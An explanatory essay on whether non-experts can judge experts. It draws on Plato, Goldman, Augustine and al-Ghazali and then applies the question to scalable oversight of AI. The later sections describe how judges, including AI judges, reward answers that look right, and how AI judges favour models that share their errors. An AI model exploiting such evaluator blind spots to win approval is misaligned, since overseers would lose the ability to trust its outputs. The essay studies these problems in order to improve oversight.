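# Does It Take an Expert to Judge an Expert? Verifying Sources That Know More Than Their Evaluators

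## The claim and the terms needed to assess it

People rely on doctors, engineers, forecasters and AI systems for answers they could not have worked out themselves, but someone has to decide which of these sources to rely on. According to an argument that goes back to Plato's *Charmides*, only a person who has an expertise can tell who else has it. If that is right, lay people choose their experts well only by luck, and nobody can verify an AI system that knows more than its human supervisors. Philosophers discuss this problem in work on testimony and expertise, and AI researchers face it when they try to supervise systems more capable than themselves.

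John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, illustrates the problem with Louis XV of France, who died of smallpox in 1774. That same year Benjamin Jesty, an English dairy farmer, protected his wife and sons against smallpox by giving them cowpox, a much milder disease. The king could have paid any price for what Jesty knew, but plenty of healers would have sold him a protection too, and nothing he knew would have let him tell Jesty from the quacks. His doctors would not have settled the matter either. According to Hektoen International (2021), the Paris Faculty of Medicine fought long and bitterly over inoculation (deliberate infection with smallpox itself, an older and riskier technique than Jesty's) and in 1768 went no further than partly tolerating it. It was folk knowledge in the eighteenth century that milkmaids caught cowpox and rarely caught smallpox, according to *The Great Inoculator*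 in the London Review of Books, but many false beliefs were folk knowledge too.

In 1796 the physician Edward Jenner gave an eight-year-old boy cowpox and then, over several months, repeatedly exposed him to smallpox material. The boy stayed well. One boy is weak evidence, but a courtier with no medical training could have understood the result, provided he knew that an unprotected child would probably have fallen ill. So Louis XV lacked both medical expertise, which takes years of study to acquire, and a test whose result he could have understood without that study.

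### Three versions of the claim

The evaluator is the person or system that must decide whether to rely on another, and the source is the person or system being assessed. The shared-capacity claim is that only an evaluator with the relevant capacity in a field can verify a source in that field. "Relevant capacity" can mean at least three things, and the claim is far more plausible on some readings than on others.

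On the production version of the claim, an evaluator must be able to produce the right answers, so only someone who could have made the diagnosis can verify the diagnostician. This is too strong as a general rule, because a person who could never find the factors of a 300-digit number can still check two proposed factors by multiplying them.

The recognition version is weaker because it requires the evaluator only to recognise the right answer when someone shows it to him, not to find it himself. The factoring case does not refute this version, because the person doing the multiplication does recognise a correct answer. Louis XV fails the requirement, since he could have heard "cowpox" from Jesty himself without recognising it as the right answer.

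On the discrimination version, the evaluator need only register some difference that goes with being right. This can be anything he is able to observe, call it E, that turns up more often when the source is right than when it is wrong. Bayes' rule gives the exact condition:

odds that the source is right, after seeing E = odds before × P(E | right) / P(E | wrong)

If the fraction equals 1 for everything the evaluator can observe, no amount of observation will teach him anything. On this reading the claim is close to a truism, but it has some substance because the evaluator also needs grounds for thinking that the fraction is above 1 rather than below it.

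A standard illustration from computer science shows how little the discrimination version requires. A man who cannot tell red from green holds two balls, one of each colour, that look identical to him. His friend claims to see a difference. The man puts the balls behind his back, flips a coin to decide whether to swap them, brings them out and asks his friend whether he did. A friend who was bluffing would get twenty such questions right about once in a million attempts. The man cannot say which ball is red, and he could not recognise the correct answer if he heard it. But he knows whether he swapped the balls, and checking his friend's answers against that is enough to show that the friend can tell them apart, though not that the ball the friend calls red is red.

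If the production version were true, no evaluator could ever verify a source that knows more than they do. If only the discrimination version is true, the question is largely empirical. The answer depends on which differences a given evaluator can detect, how closely those differences correlate with being right, and whether they still do when sources have a reason to fake them. The last worry is known as Goodhart's law, the tendency of a proxy (an observable sign that stands in for the quality the evaluator cares about) to stop tracking its target once people use it for selection or reward.

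### Whether a hearer needs reasons

Most of what people believe about history, medicine or last night's match comes from testimony, which is anything a source asserts that others may believe on its word. Philosophers disagree about what entitles a hearer to believe testimony. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* sorts most of their answers into two camps.

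Reductionists, following David Hume, hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think a speaker reliable, and that these reasons must not ultimately rest on more testimony. Otherwise, they argue, a reader could justifiably believe any anonymous blogger he had no particular reason to doubt. Global reductionists require reasons to think that testimony in general is reliable. Such reasons are hard to give without circularity, since a hearer who checks Alice's word against Bill's must then check Bill's against someone else's. Local reductionists require only reasons to trust a particular speaker on a particular occasion. Their critics point to three-year-olds, who have no such reasons to trust their parents yet seem to learn from them, and to the traveller who asks a stranger the way to his hotel.

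Non-reductionists, following Thomas Reid, hold that a hearer has a presumptive right to believe what he is told unless he has grounds for doubt. On this view, children and travellers are justified in believing what they are told. But the view is too permissive in other cases. Suppose someone finds a notebook dropped by aliens, written in what looks like English, which reports that tigers ate some of their friends. He has no particular reason to doubt the report, but it would still be odd to believe it on that basis alone.

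The dispute matters here because strict reductionism, combined with the shared-capacity claim, implies that lay people have almost no justified beliefs on expert matters. Strict reductionism requires the hearer to have reasons to think the expert reliable, and according to the shared-capacity claim, a lay hearer cannot get them from his own resources. Non-reductionism avoids that implication for a single expert whom nobody contradicts, but it helps much less when experts disagree. As Goldman (2001) points out in *Experts*, a hearer may start with some right to believe each of two speakers, but he cannot end up entitled to believe both if they contradict each other, and the presumption in favor of each gives him no way to choose. Even with one speaker, evidence can overturn the presumption. Goldman imagines a man resting in a parked car with his eyes shut while someone nearby describes the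 passing traffic. The man may reasonably believe the descriptions until he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold.

So whichever camp is right, a hearer who faces rival experts needs evidence about the experts themselves. Can a lay person have any?

### Hardwig's blind trust

The philosopher John Hardwig gave the modern argument for pessimism, though he meant it as a defence of relying on experts. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), he considers a layman who has not done the inquiry behind an expert's belief, could not do it, and cannot assess the expert's evidence or perhaps even understand it. Hardwig argues that this layman can still be rational in believing the expert if he has good reasons to believe that the expert has good reasons. Otherwise, we would have to say that people become less rational as their culture learns more, since each of them can check a smaller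 share of what it knows.

Experts are in the same position towards one another. Hardwig's example is a 1983 particle physics article with 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how a given number in it was obtained. The experimentalists could not have done the theoretical work that their result might call for, most theorists could not have run the experiment, and neither group could have built the equipment.

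Hardwig comes very close to the shared-capacity claim when he asks how a layman can have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons. He argues that someone who does not know what the expert's reasons are, or why they are good, cannot determine whether the person is an expert at all. Shrewd questions will expose only the more obvious quacks. A patient who suspects that his doctor is incompetent would generally "have to know what doctors know" to find out. He can ask other doctors, but then he relies on more experts, whom he can check no better. Hardwig does allow a layman who finds bias or bad faith to refuse to defer. Where the best experts disagree, he thinks the layman must suspend belief or settle the matter on a basis that is admittedly not rational.

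Goldman notes that in 1991 Hardwig first called such trust "at least partially blind" and then dropped the qualifier. To Goldman, "blind" suggests that a lay person cannot be rationally justified in trusting an expert. That is harsher than anything in Hardwig's 1985 article, which explicitly calls the layman's belief rationally justified. Still, two parts of Hardwig's position are hard to reconcile. If the layman's belief is rational because he has good reasons to think the expert competent, and if judging competence generally requires having it, then it is unclear where those reasons come from. Hardwig also insists that they are evidence only that the expert knows what he is talking about, not evidence for what the expert asserts. *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* argues against this "no-evidence thesis".

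### Goldman's problem and his five kinds of evidence

Goldman asks whether novices, while remaining novices, can justifiably judge one expert more credible than another. A novice is an evaluator who has no opinions in the field that they trust enough to use. Novices therefore can't use the method scientists use on their colleagues, which is to check how often a colleague agrees with what they already believe. They also can't study the subject first, because they would then stop being novices. Goldman defines an expert as someone who has many true beliefs in the field and the skill to reach true answers to new questions in it. A reputation for these things is not enough.

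He then lists five places where a novice might look for evidence, without claiming that there are no others:

- The arguments that the rivals offer for their own views and against each other's. A novice can seldom judge the premises. He may notice, though, that one expert has an answer to every objection while the other leaves objections standing, and he can treat that as a sign of greater expertise. Goldman calls this indirect argumentative justification and warns that a well-coached witness can imitate it.
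- Agreement from other experts. Numbers add nothing if the extra voices only repeat a leader.
- Appraisals of the rivals by other experts, which include degrees, accreditation and other credentials.
- The rivals' interests and biases. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions and only 5% of those with drug-company sponsors did.
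- Track records, meaning how often each rival has been right before. Goldman thinks this may be the novice's best evidence.

To score an expert's track record, a novice must know which past answers were correct, and this is the kind of thing a novice does not know. Goldman's reply depends on a distinction between esoteric statements, whose truth a given novice cannot find out at a given time, and exoteric statements, whose truth he can. A statement may be esoteric because the novice does not understand it, or because he understands it but cannot check it. The same statement can move from one class to the other. Goldman's example is a prediction that there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a certain day in 2130. The prediction is esoteric for ordinary people in 2000, but on the day itself anyone in the street can check it by looking up. Likewise, someone who has no idea how to repair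 an air conditioner can tell afterwards whether the repair worked. In 1774 a forecast that a child with cowpox would survive exposure to smallpox was esoteric for everyone at Versailles, but watching the child for a few months would have made it exoteric.

If a person is repeatedly right about things that were esoteric when she said them, and she could have given many wrong answers, luck is a poor explanation. The novice can infer that she has some way of knowing that he lacks, without learning what it is. This directly answers Hardwig and meets the demand of the discrimination version, though not that of the production version. But Goldman concedes that a juror cannot collect the track records of expert witnesses, and he describes his conclusion as mixed.

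Grundmann, in a later work also called *Experts*, is less hopeful about most of the list. He accepts that track records work in some fields, but many fields make few predictions, and many predictions come true only in a laboratory, where lay people cannot read the result. Performance in argument is a worse sign. If the novice counts all objections and replies, a quack may score at least as well as a competent expert. If he counts only good objections and correct replies, the sign becomes reliable, but he needs expertise to apply it, so the shared-capacity claim now applies to reading the signs. Grundmann proposes that lay people should treat membership of the scientific community as a mark of minimal expertise and follow the consensus within it, as long as they have no evidence that science has stopped selecting its members properly. Lay people would then have to judge whether the institution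 is working properly instead of judging individual scientists.

### Evaluators of AI systems

The same problem arises in supervising AI because developers rely largely on evaluators' judgments to train and approve their systems. In one common method, people compare two answers from a model and mark the better one, and training then makes answers like the preferred one more likely. Often another model, sometimes a weaker one, does the marking. Developers also decide whether to release a system partly on tests scored by people or models. This works tolerably well while the evaluators can tell good answers from bad. When they cannot, as with a proof that none of them can follow or a large program with a flaw none of them would spot, they choose the answer that looks right, and an error they miss is rewarded as much as a correct answer.

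These evaluators differ from Hardwig's patient in two ways, one that makes their task easier and one that makes it harder. An evaluator can ask an AI system the same question a thousand times, vary the wording and plant questions whose answers he already knows, which no doctor would tolerate from a patient. But a patient's opinion of his doctor does little to shape the doctor, whereas training shapes the model towards whatever wins approval and can therefore widen any gap between seeming right and being right.

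Researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods meant to let people or weaker models supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. If the production version of the shared-capacity claim were true, no such method could work. If the recognition version were true, these methods could work only on tasks whose answers the evaluator can check once he sees them. Under the discrimination version, a method needs only to give the evaluator some difference he can detect and keep that difference correlated with the truth, even as training tends to weaken the correlation.

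## Two arguments that judge and expert must share a skill

Plato has Socrates argue that only a doctor can test a doctor, because only a doctor can assess what doctors say and do. Some recent philosophers argue that people are entitled to trust one another because their minds work in much the same way, which makes it unclear what could entitle anyone to trust a source whose mind works differently.

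### Only a doctor can test a doctor

The doctor argument comes up in Plato's *Charmides* (translated 1927) during a discussion of temperance, the Greek virtue of self-control and good sense. Critias defines temperance as a "science of science", a knowledge whose only subject is knowledge and the lack of it. Socrates doubts that such a science exists, but he grants it for the sake of argument and asks what good it would do. The two men had hoped that temperate people could tell who knows what. Such people would do only what they understood and leave everything else to those who understood it, so a city under their rule would make no mistakes. Socrates is in effect asking whether a ruler with no trade of his own could pick the right person for every job.

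He concludes that the ruler could not. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Someone who knows only about knowledge can tell that a person knows something, but not what the person knows. People know health through medicine and building through the builder's art, not through temperance.
2. What makes medicine different from other sciences is its subject, health and disease.
3. So anyone who wants to find out whether a man is a doctor must examine him on health and disease, and ask whether what he says is true and what he does is right.
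4. Nobody can judge either of those things without the medical art.
5. Therefore only a doctor can tell a doctor from someone who pretends to be one, or who wrongly believes he is one.
6. The same holds for every other expertise.

Plato may have wanted readers to recall the opening of the dialogue, where Critias passes Socrates off to the young Charmides as a doctor. If the argument is sound, Charmides had no way to find out that Socrates was not one.

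Step 1 grants that the temperate man can tell that someone has some knowledge, which means he can already catch a pretender who knows nothing at all. He will miss only a pretender who knows something else, such as a horse-breeder posing as a physician. Yet Socrates concludes that the temperate man cannot tell people who have knowledge from people who have none. Perhaps he means none of the knowledge they claim, which would make him consistent. Either way, nobody has a sense that detects knowledge in general. The nearest thing would be a test that works in any field, such as checking whether a person contradicts himself. Socrates is famous for using this test, but he does not consider it here.

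Socrates takes step 2 oddly far. He says that because medicine is a science, and knowing about sciences belongs to temperance, the doctor knows about health but "knows nothing about medicine". If he meant this strictly, even a doctor could not tell whether a colleague had medical science, and the examiner would have to be both a doctor and temperate. But he soon adds, without argument, that craftsmen can usually recognise others in their own craft. The doctors of the Paris Faculty who fought over inoculation could recognise one another as physicians because they had all studied medicine, yet they still disagreed about which of them was right about smallpox. So even if Socrates has shown that a judge needs the expert's skill, he has not shown that the skill is enough.

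### Evidence from outside the subject

Step 3 will look doubtful to most readers. Socrates reasons that because medicine is about health and disease, the examiner must look at those and not at "foreign things". But evidence that somebody has a skill can come from outside the skill's subject. The man who could not tell red from green tested his friend's colour vision against a record of coin flips, which have nothing to do with colour. Most of Goldman's five kinds of evidence, such as a doctor's credentials, also lie outside medicine. A pretender can fake some of them, and none is conclusive, but they are still evidence.

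Step 4 is too strong even for evidence that lies inside medicine. Some medical statements become exoteric, in Goldman's sense. For example, when a doctor tells a patient that he will be walking by Friday, anyone can check on Friday whether he is. Socrates is right about most of what doctors say at the time they say it, including nearly every diagnosis. He is also right that a good result does not prove that the doctor acted well, since some patients recover in spite of their treatment. But a single result is still weak evidence of whether the doctor acted well.

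Plato's defenders can fairly reply that Socrates and Critias had more than weak evidence in mind. They wanted rulers whose city would live entirely "without error", and picking the right doctor four times out of five would not achieve that. If telling a doctor from a pretender means doing it reliably and understanding why the doctor is right, then it is plausible that only doctors can do it. But this defence makes the conclusion much less alarming. Someone who needs a surgeon wants a good chance of getting a competent one, and he would not be greatly troubled to learn that his choice fell short of scientific knowledge.

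The generalisation in step 6 is also doubtful, because fields differ in how much an outsider can see. A passenger knows whether the ship reached port, but it is much harder to say how a citizen could tell whether a statesman understands justice, which is one of Socrates' own examples of a science. *Plato on Democracy and Expertise* cites the philosopher Renford Bambrough's objection that Plato begs the question when he compares politics with navigation and medicine, because the comparison assumes that experts can settle political questions as they settle questions of craft. If Bambrough is right, people may fail to find experts in some fields because those fields have none.

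Socrates ends up suggesting something milder, that a person who understands what knowledge is may learn other subjects more easily and be better at testing other people on the subjects he has learnt. On this view, a general skill in judging makes a doctor a better judge of doctors, but it doesn't enable people who aren't doctors to judge them. Socrates soon becomes dissatisfied even with this, and wonders whether it would be such a great benefit if everyone did only what he knew and left the rest to others.

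### Exposing ignorance and certifying knowledge

The argument is awkward for Socrates to make. In Plato's *Apology*, the speech Socrates gives at his trial, he denies having the wisdom people credit him with, and he was known for questioning people who claimed to be wise. If only those who know a subject can test others on it, it is hard to see how a man who disclaims knowledge could have tested anybody.

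Rasmussen (2006), in *Resolving Inconsistencies in Plato*, finds that the two dialogues conflict. In the *Apology*, Socrates knows that he is worthless with respect to knowledge, and Plato presents this self-knowledge as something everyone should seek. In the *Charmides*, Socrates argues that such knowledge is impossible and, even if possible, useless. Rasmussen proposes that Plato wrote these dialogues as challenges to the reader more than as statements of doctrine. Readers should notice that the refutation only seems to succeed and work out what is wrong with its model of knowledge. If so, philosophers who cite the *Charmides* for the view that only experts can judge experts are treating an argument that Plato meant readers to question as his conclusion.

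Henry (2023), in *Socrates the Expert*, takes Socrates' questioning more at face value and argues that Socrates was an expert in recognising experts. Henry finds in the dialogues a decision procedure for recognising them, derived from a view about what expertise is, and thinks it supports Socrates' argument that nobody can be an expert in ethics. If Henry is right, recognising experts is a separate skill that a person could have without having the skills he looks for in others, and step 4 is false.

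We can explain a good part of what Socrates does without going that far. Suppose a self-styled doctor says that every fever calls for bleeding, that one must never bleed a child, and that children get fevers. An examiner who knows no medicine needs only an ordinary grasp of the words and a little logic to see that these statements can't all be true. He can't say which is false, but he knows that the man is wrong about something in the field he claims to have mastered.

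In a Gresham College lecture on experts and politics, Lane (2024) argues that Socratic questioning reveals that many self-proclaimed experts are not experts. She adds that people with real expertise in some respects may still be prone to biases such as motivated reasoning. This limits what a contradiction can prove. A good doctor may state a rule carelessly and forget the exception, or contradict himself while defending a favourite treatment. The contradiction shows that he has made a mistake, but deciding that he lacks medical expertise requires a further judgment.

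Certifying knowledge is harder, because a person can be consistent and still wrong about everything. Suppose 90% of real doctors and 30% of pretenders can answer questions for an hour without contradicting themselves. A contradiction then divides the odds that someone is a doctor by seven, and an hour without one triples them. If the pretenders rehearse until 80% of them pass, an hour without a contradiction raises the odds by only an eighth, and a contradiction only halves them. The test has lost most of its value because the pretenders rehearsed, even though the examiner's logic is as good as before.

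Judging the answers by how convincing they sound would be even worse. *Plato on Democracy and Expertise* recounts that in another of Plato's dialogues, the rhetorician Gorgias boasts that the orator will be more persuasive than the doctor. Gorgias adds that the orator should not use this power to rob the doctor of his reputation.

### How much of the skill a judge needs

Later writers took up the same problem in religion, where a person who chose the wrong guide could lose his soul. In the late fourth century, Augustine asked in *On the Profit of Believing* how fools could find a wise man to obey. By "wise" he meant having knowledge of God and man and living accordingly, so a brilliant doctor could still be a fool. Many people claim to have wisdom, he observed, but they disagree about it so much that at most one of them can be right.

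Augustine answers that fools cannot find the wise man, and his reason is more general than Plato's. Nobody can recognise a thing by its signs unless he already knows what they are signs of. This is no obstacle with gold and silver, which a man can know by sight without owning any. But the mind perceives wisdom within itself, and "to have it is nothing else than to see". A fool who could see wisdom would therefore have it and no longer be a fool. So a fool does not know wisdom, and cannot recognise it in anyone else.

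The premise about signs is false as it stands. A tenant who doesn't know what carbon monoxide is can still leave the house when the alarm goes off. But somebody had to establish that the alarm goes off when the gas is present, and that person needed another way to detect the gas. Augustine could fairly ask who does this for the fool. If the fool has never been able to pick out a wise man, he can't have noticed what wise men have in common, and if someone tells him, he has to decide whether to believe that person. The fool therefore needs some reason to think that a sign accompanies wisdom, as well as the sign itself.

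The comparison with gold also limits the argument. A mended leg is much more like gold than like wisdom, because people can see it without having the skill that produced it. Socrates chose medicine as his main example, but Augustine's reasoning does not apply to medicine where its results are visible. Augustine also claims only that the fool cannot find the wise man "by most sure knowledge", which leaves room for a well-founded guess.

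Augustine's own solution is to rely on authority, so that the fool does not have to judge wisdom. He holds that only authority moves fools to hasten towards wisdom, and that although it is wretched to be deceived by authority, it is more wretched not to be moved at all. Miracles help because fools use their eyes more readily than their minds. In effect, the fool goes by the miracles he sees instead of trying to recognize wisdom. The obvious worry is that the miracles may have no connection with the truth of the teaching.

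The Muslim theologian al-Ghazālī, in *Deliverance from Error* (translated 1980), had that worry about miracles. Suppose, he writes, that someone claims that three is more than ten and turns a stick into a snake to prove it. Al-Ghazālī would wonder how the man did it, but he would not doubt that ten is more than three. He also did not want anyone to accept a prophet because of such a feat alone, since it might be magic. He preferred that people study what the prophet taught and test it in their own lives, many thousands of times if necessary.

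Al-Ghazālī's account of how people recognise experts is less strict than Plato's. He argues that a person who learns something about medicine and then reads Galen's works can know that Galen was a physician, without taking anyone's word for it or being Galen's equal. Similarly, he says that a student who comes to understand arithmetic also comes to understand that his teacher knows it and teaches it correctly. A student who could not have worked out long division alone can still see that it is right once the teacher has shown him how it goes.

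But al-Ghazālī sets a far higher standard for finding mistakes. He writes that to see what is unsound in a science, one must first equal its most learned master and then surpass him. He tried to meet this standard before attacking the philosophers. While teaching three hundred students in Baghdad, he spent a little under two years reading philosophy in his free hours, and then nearly another year going back over it.

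These two standards are compatible if recognising a physician is a different task from recognising that the physician is right. A little knowledge of medicine may be enough to see that Galen knows the field as people then understood it, but it is not enough to catch his errors, especially for a student who learnt from books that followed him. Such a student would find Galen impressive partly because he shared Galen's mistakes. Anyone who uses a modest education to judge an expert runs this risk, and it is greatest when the expert, or the expert's teachers, supplied the education.

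Al-Ghazālī describes a different error. Admirers of the Greek philosophers saw how exact the philosophers' mathematics was and assumed their metaphysics was just as good. He answers that a person skilled in one field is not necessarily skilled in every field, and that only someone who has studied the matter thoroughly will know where a given thinker is strong. A judge who has confirmed a source's ability in one subject has very little evidence of its ability in another, unless he has some reason to think the two abilities go together.

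Al-Ghazālī also had a way to expose people who knew nothing. One sect held that the truth could come only from an infallible Imam, or religious leader, who was in hiding. He granted for the sake of argument that they had found the right Imam, and asked what they had learnt from him. They did not even understand the problems he put to them, and told him he would have to go to the Imam. An onlooker with no theology could see that they had no answer, but only someone with al-Ghazālī's learning could have chosen the problems or assessed an answer.

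### From trusting oneself to trusting others

A patient does not share his doctor's medical knowledge, but he does share eyes, memory and the ability to reason. Richard Foley builds a right to trust other people on this sort of likeness, and Keith Lehrer and Linda Zagzebski reason in a similar way. In outline, the argument has three steps:

1. A person reasonably trusts her own senses, memory and reasoning, though she cannot prove them reliable without using them.
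2. Other people's faculties are much like hers.
3. So she would be inconsistent if she trusted her own faculties and gave no weight at all to theirs.

Foley concludes that it is reasonable to let other people's opinions influence us even when we have no special information about how reliable they are. He calls this fundamental authority. He distinguishes it from derivative authority, which comes from reasons to think that a particular person's abilities, information or circumstances put him in a good position to know.

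Goldman questions whether Foley can call the first kind fundamental. If the right to trust others rests on self-trust and on others' similarity to oneself, it presumably rests on evidence of that similarity. Foley also holds that a person who disagrees with someone else has more reason, at least at first, to trust herself. Goldman asks why a fundamental trust in others should carry less weight than trust in oneself.

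In everyday life the first of these objections hardly matters, because everyone has ample evidence that other people see and remember much as they do. It matters a great deal when people differ in what they know. A novice who does not trust her own opinions about the heart has no reason to trust a cardiologist's if all she knows about him is that his faculties are like hers. She needs to know that he has used those faculties for years on things she has never studied. His authority over her is therefore derivative, because it depends on a fact about his abilities and opportunities. The similarity gives her reason to think that a mind like hers could learn cardiology by studying it, but not that he has learned it.

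Goldman makes the same point with an example. Someone in the street asserts a sophisticated mathematical proposition, which the hearer understands but has never considered. Whether she should believe it depends a good deal on whether the speaker is a mathematics professor she knows or a nine-year-old child. Both have human faculties, but she has different evidence about what each is in a position to know.

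Goldman also tentatively suggests that trust in others might start from evidence after all. Adults talk to small children mostly about things in plain view, such as the furry cat or the toy under the piano. The child can see the cat and can also see that the speaker is looking at it. (The psychologist Simon Baron-Cohen has proposed that children have a mental mechanism for detecting where other people are looking.) The child has therefore seen many cases in which people talked about things they were in a position to know, and can generalize to cases where it can't see what the speaker saw.

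If this account is right, the child needs to share a capacity with the speaker only for the early cases, and extrapolates from them afterward. Extrapolating is fairly safe with other people because they resemble the child. For example, someone who can see the cat in this room can probably see the one next door. It is less safe with a source whose abilities may weaken where a person's would not.

### Sources that are not like us

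AI systems may be sources of that kind. A user can confirm that a system correctly answers the questions she can check, but she has much less reason than the child does to assume that it will do equally well on the ones she can't. The system's humanlike writing gives her little additional reason to assume this. Because it learned from text that people wrote, it can write like a well-informed person whether or not it reaches its answers in a way that would make such a person reliable.

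Foley's argument, if it works, shows that similarity gives a reason for trust, but people can have other reasons to trust a source unlike themselves. They rely on thermometers, which resemble them in no relevant way, because somebody has checked thermometers against other measurements. An unlike source loses the presumption in its favour, so a user needs evidence to rely on it.

Similarity plays no part in Tyler Burge's version of the presumption, so it might seem to avoid this. His Acceptance Principle, which Goldman quotes, is a form of the non-reductionist right to believe what one is told, and Burge insists that it does not depend on experience. Its wording covers anything intelligible that is presented as true, so it appears to apply to a sentence on a screen as well as to one from a neighbour.

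Whether it really does depends partly on whether an AI system can give testimony. Those who think it can't can point out that a person who asserts something vouches for it. He can be sincere or insincere, and others can hold him to account if he is wrong. If none of this is true of an AI system, its output is closer to an instrument reading, and a user needs grounds for trusting the instrument before she believes the reading. But unlike a thermometer reading, an AI system's output consists of claims in ordinary language, often with reasons attached, and the user can question the system and get a reply. People also take these claims at face value, much as they take each other's.

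Some philosophers also hold that testimony passes justification from speaker to hearer, so that the hearer's justification depends partly on the speaker's own. On that view, a user would have to worry about whether an AI system can be justified in believing anything. Goldman sets this view aside for human experts, for a practical reason that applies equally to AI systems. Someone choosing between two speakers can use only what is available to her, including whatever the speakers offer in their own defence, and she has no access to justification that exists only in their minds.

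Whether AI output counts as testimony therefore matters less to an evaluator than one might expect. Even if it does count, and each answer has a presumption in its favour, that presumption does not help her when two systems disagree or one system changes its answer, just as it did not help with rival experts. She then has to look for evidence of reliability, which she would have needed from the start if the output were not testimony. The presumption helps her only when nothing has visibly gone wrong, which is when she is least likely to seek it.

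Neither argument establishes the production version of the shared-capacity claim. Socrates says that the examiner would have to be a doctor because the examiner must judge whether the doctor's words are true, but judging an answer does not always require the ability to find it. His argument supports the recognition version, for statements that only medical knowledge can assess and for judges who are not allowed to make mistakes. Augustine also supports the recognition version, but only for wisdom, where he thinks that recognising it and having it are the same. The argument from self-trust supports neither of these versions, since a person can share a speaker's faculties without being able to recognise a single right answer in the speaker's field. At most it supports the discrimination version, with similarity as one possible ground for an evaluator's trust.

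## Agreement as a measure of reliability

Few evaluators are complete novices. A patient who has lived with an illness for years has opinions about it, and a programmer can often tell what some parts of a large program do, even if they could not have written it. These evaluators can compare a source's answers with their own and trust the source more when the answers match more often.

Philip Kitcher, a philosopher of science, described this procedure in 1993 in his account of how scientists decide which colleagues to believe. In Goldman's summary, a scientist calibrates a colleague directly when she judges his authority by her own opinions about a subject, and indirectly when she judges it by the opinions of other scientists whom she has already calibrated directly. Both methods start from her own opinions, so a novice can't use either. Al-Ghazālī's reader, who knew a little medicine and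 recognised Galen as a physician, was calibrating Galen directly.

A little arithmetic shows that calibration can work even when the evaluator's opinions are worse than the source's. This holds even though, when a poor judge disagrees with a good expert, the judge is usually the one who is wrong. If the evaluator had to be at least as good as the source, calibration would be useless for sources that know more than their evaluators, the sources at issue here.

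### What a weak evaluator can learn

Suppose that every question has a yes-or-no answer, that the evaluator is right with probability p, and that the source is right with probability s. Suppose also that their errors are conditionally independent, which means that, given the true answer, an error by one makes an error by the other neither more nor less likely. They agree when both are right and when both are wrong, so

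agreement rate = ps + (1 − p)(1 − s)

An evaluator who is right 60% of the time will agree with a 90%-accurate source on 58% of questions (both are right on 54% and both wrong on 4%), and with a 60%-accurate source on 52%. So he agrees more often with the better source, even though it knows far more than he does. But the gap is only six percentage points, so he needs about 1,075 answers from each source to distinguish it from noise by the usual standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference).

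An evaluator who is right 80% of the time agrees with the same two sources on 74% and 56% of questions, and needs about 106 answers from each to tell them apart. In general, if the evaluator is right with probability p, the gap between the two agreement rates is (2p − 1) times the gap between the sources' accuracies. An evaluator who is guessing (p = 0.5) agrees with every source half the time, so asking more questions won't help him tell them apart. Below 0.5, the evaluator agrees more often with the worse source. Someone who is right only 40% of the time agrees with the better source on 42% of questions and with the worse one on 48%, so he will choose the wrong source unless he knows that he is usually wrong.

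The evaluator must therefore be more accurate than chance, but he can be far less accurate than the source. A less accurate evaluator needs to ask more questions, and asking them costs much less with an AI system than with a cardiologist.

Ranking two sources is easier than estimating how accurate either of them is, because the estimate requires the evaluator to know his own accuracy. If he is right 60% of the time but thinks he is right 70% of the time, and he agrees with a source 58% of the time, he will conclude that the source is right 70% of the time when it is actually right 90% of the time. If he makes the cruder mistake of blaming the source for every disagreement, he will conclude that a source that is never wrong is right only 60% of the time.

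Indirect calibration makes up for some of this. Once the weak evaluator has found the 90% source, he can compare other sources with it instead of with his own opinions. The 90% source will agree with another 90% source on 82% of questions and with a 60% source on 58%, and about 53 answers from each are enough to tell them apart. He needs the thousand questions only once, provided that the first source's errors are independent of those of the sources he compares with it.

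### When evaluator and source make the same mistakes

All of this depends on the source's errors being independent of the evaluator's. Suppose an evaluator is right on 80% of questions, and a source makes all of his mistakes and is also wrong on another 20% of the questions. The source is right only 60% of the time, but it agrees with him on 80% of questions, since they are right together on 60% and wrong together on 20%. The independent source with 90% accuracy agrees with him on only 74%, so if he judges by agreement, he will prefer the 60% source. He also can't tell the 60% source from one that is never wrong, which would agree with him on 80% as well. Asking more questions only makes him more confident in the wrong ranking.

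AI developers face this problem when they use one language model (an AI system that produces text) to mark another's answers. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) investigated whether AI judges favour models that make the same mistakes they do.

They first needed a measure of similarity that accuracy alone would not inflate, since two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions anyway. They worked out how often independent models of given accuracies would agree, using the formula above with wrong answers spread evenly over the wrong options. Then they measured how far the actual agreement exceeded that figure, as a share of the most it could have:

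similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A score of zero means that two models agree exactly as often as independent models would, and a positive score means that they make some of the same mistakes. (Goel and colleagues used the probabilities that each model gives to all the options, so the score also registers near misses.)

They then took 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions in 14 fields, and asked 39 models each question twice, once with the answer options and once without. Nine judge models marked the free-text answers right or wrong without an answer key. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's true accuracy and its similarity to each judge.

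The judges' scores correlated at 0.84 on average with how similar the judged model was to the judge. Accuracy explains much of this, because accurate models resemble accurate judges and deserve high scores. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, but remained statistically significant for all nine. For example, as a judge, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B passed 71% of the answers from a much smaller model in its own family and 67% of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model got 51% right on the multiple-choice version and the smaller model 41%.

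The more capable judges gave more weight to accuracy, and similarity mattered most with small judges, so a better judge reduces the problem without removing it. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that their study is correlational. Nobody knows how to make a model less similar to its judge without changing its ability, and something correlated with similarity, such as a shared writing style, may account for part of the effect.

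In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used a cruder judge, a model that counted another model's answer as right if it matched its own. Each judge underrated models more accurate than itself, because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had got wrong. It also tended to overrate less accurate models, especially those from the same company as the judge.

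Only the overrating is evidence of shared errors. On a test with four options, a judge with independent errors would underrate every model that does better than guessing, because it would reject many right answers and rarely match a wrong one. To overrate a model, the judges in this study must have accepted wrong answers that matched their own. The underrating is still a problem for scalable oversight, where the sources are by definition better than the judge. Training a model to match such a judge penalises it for being right where the judge is wrong.

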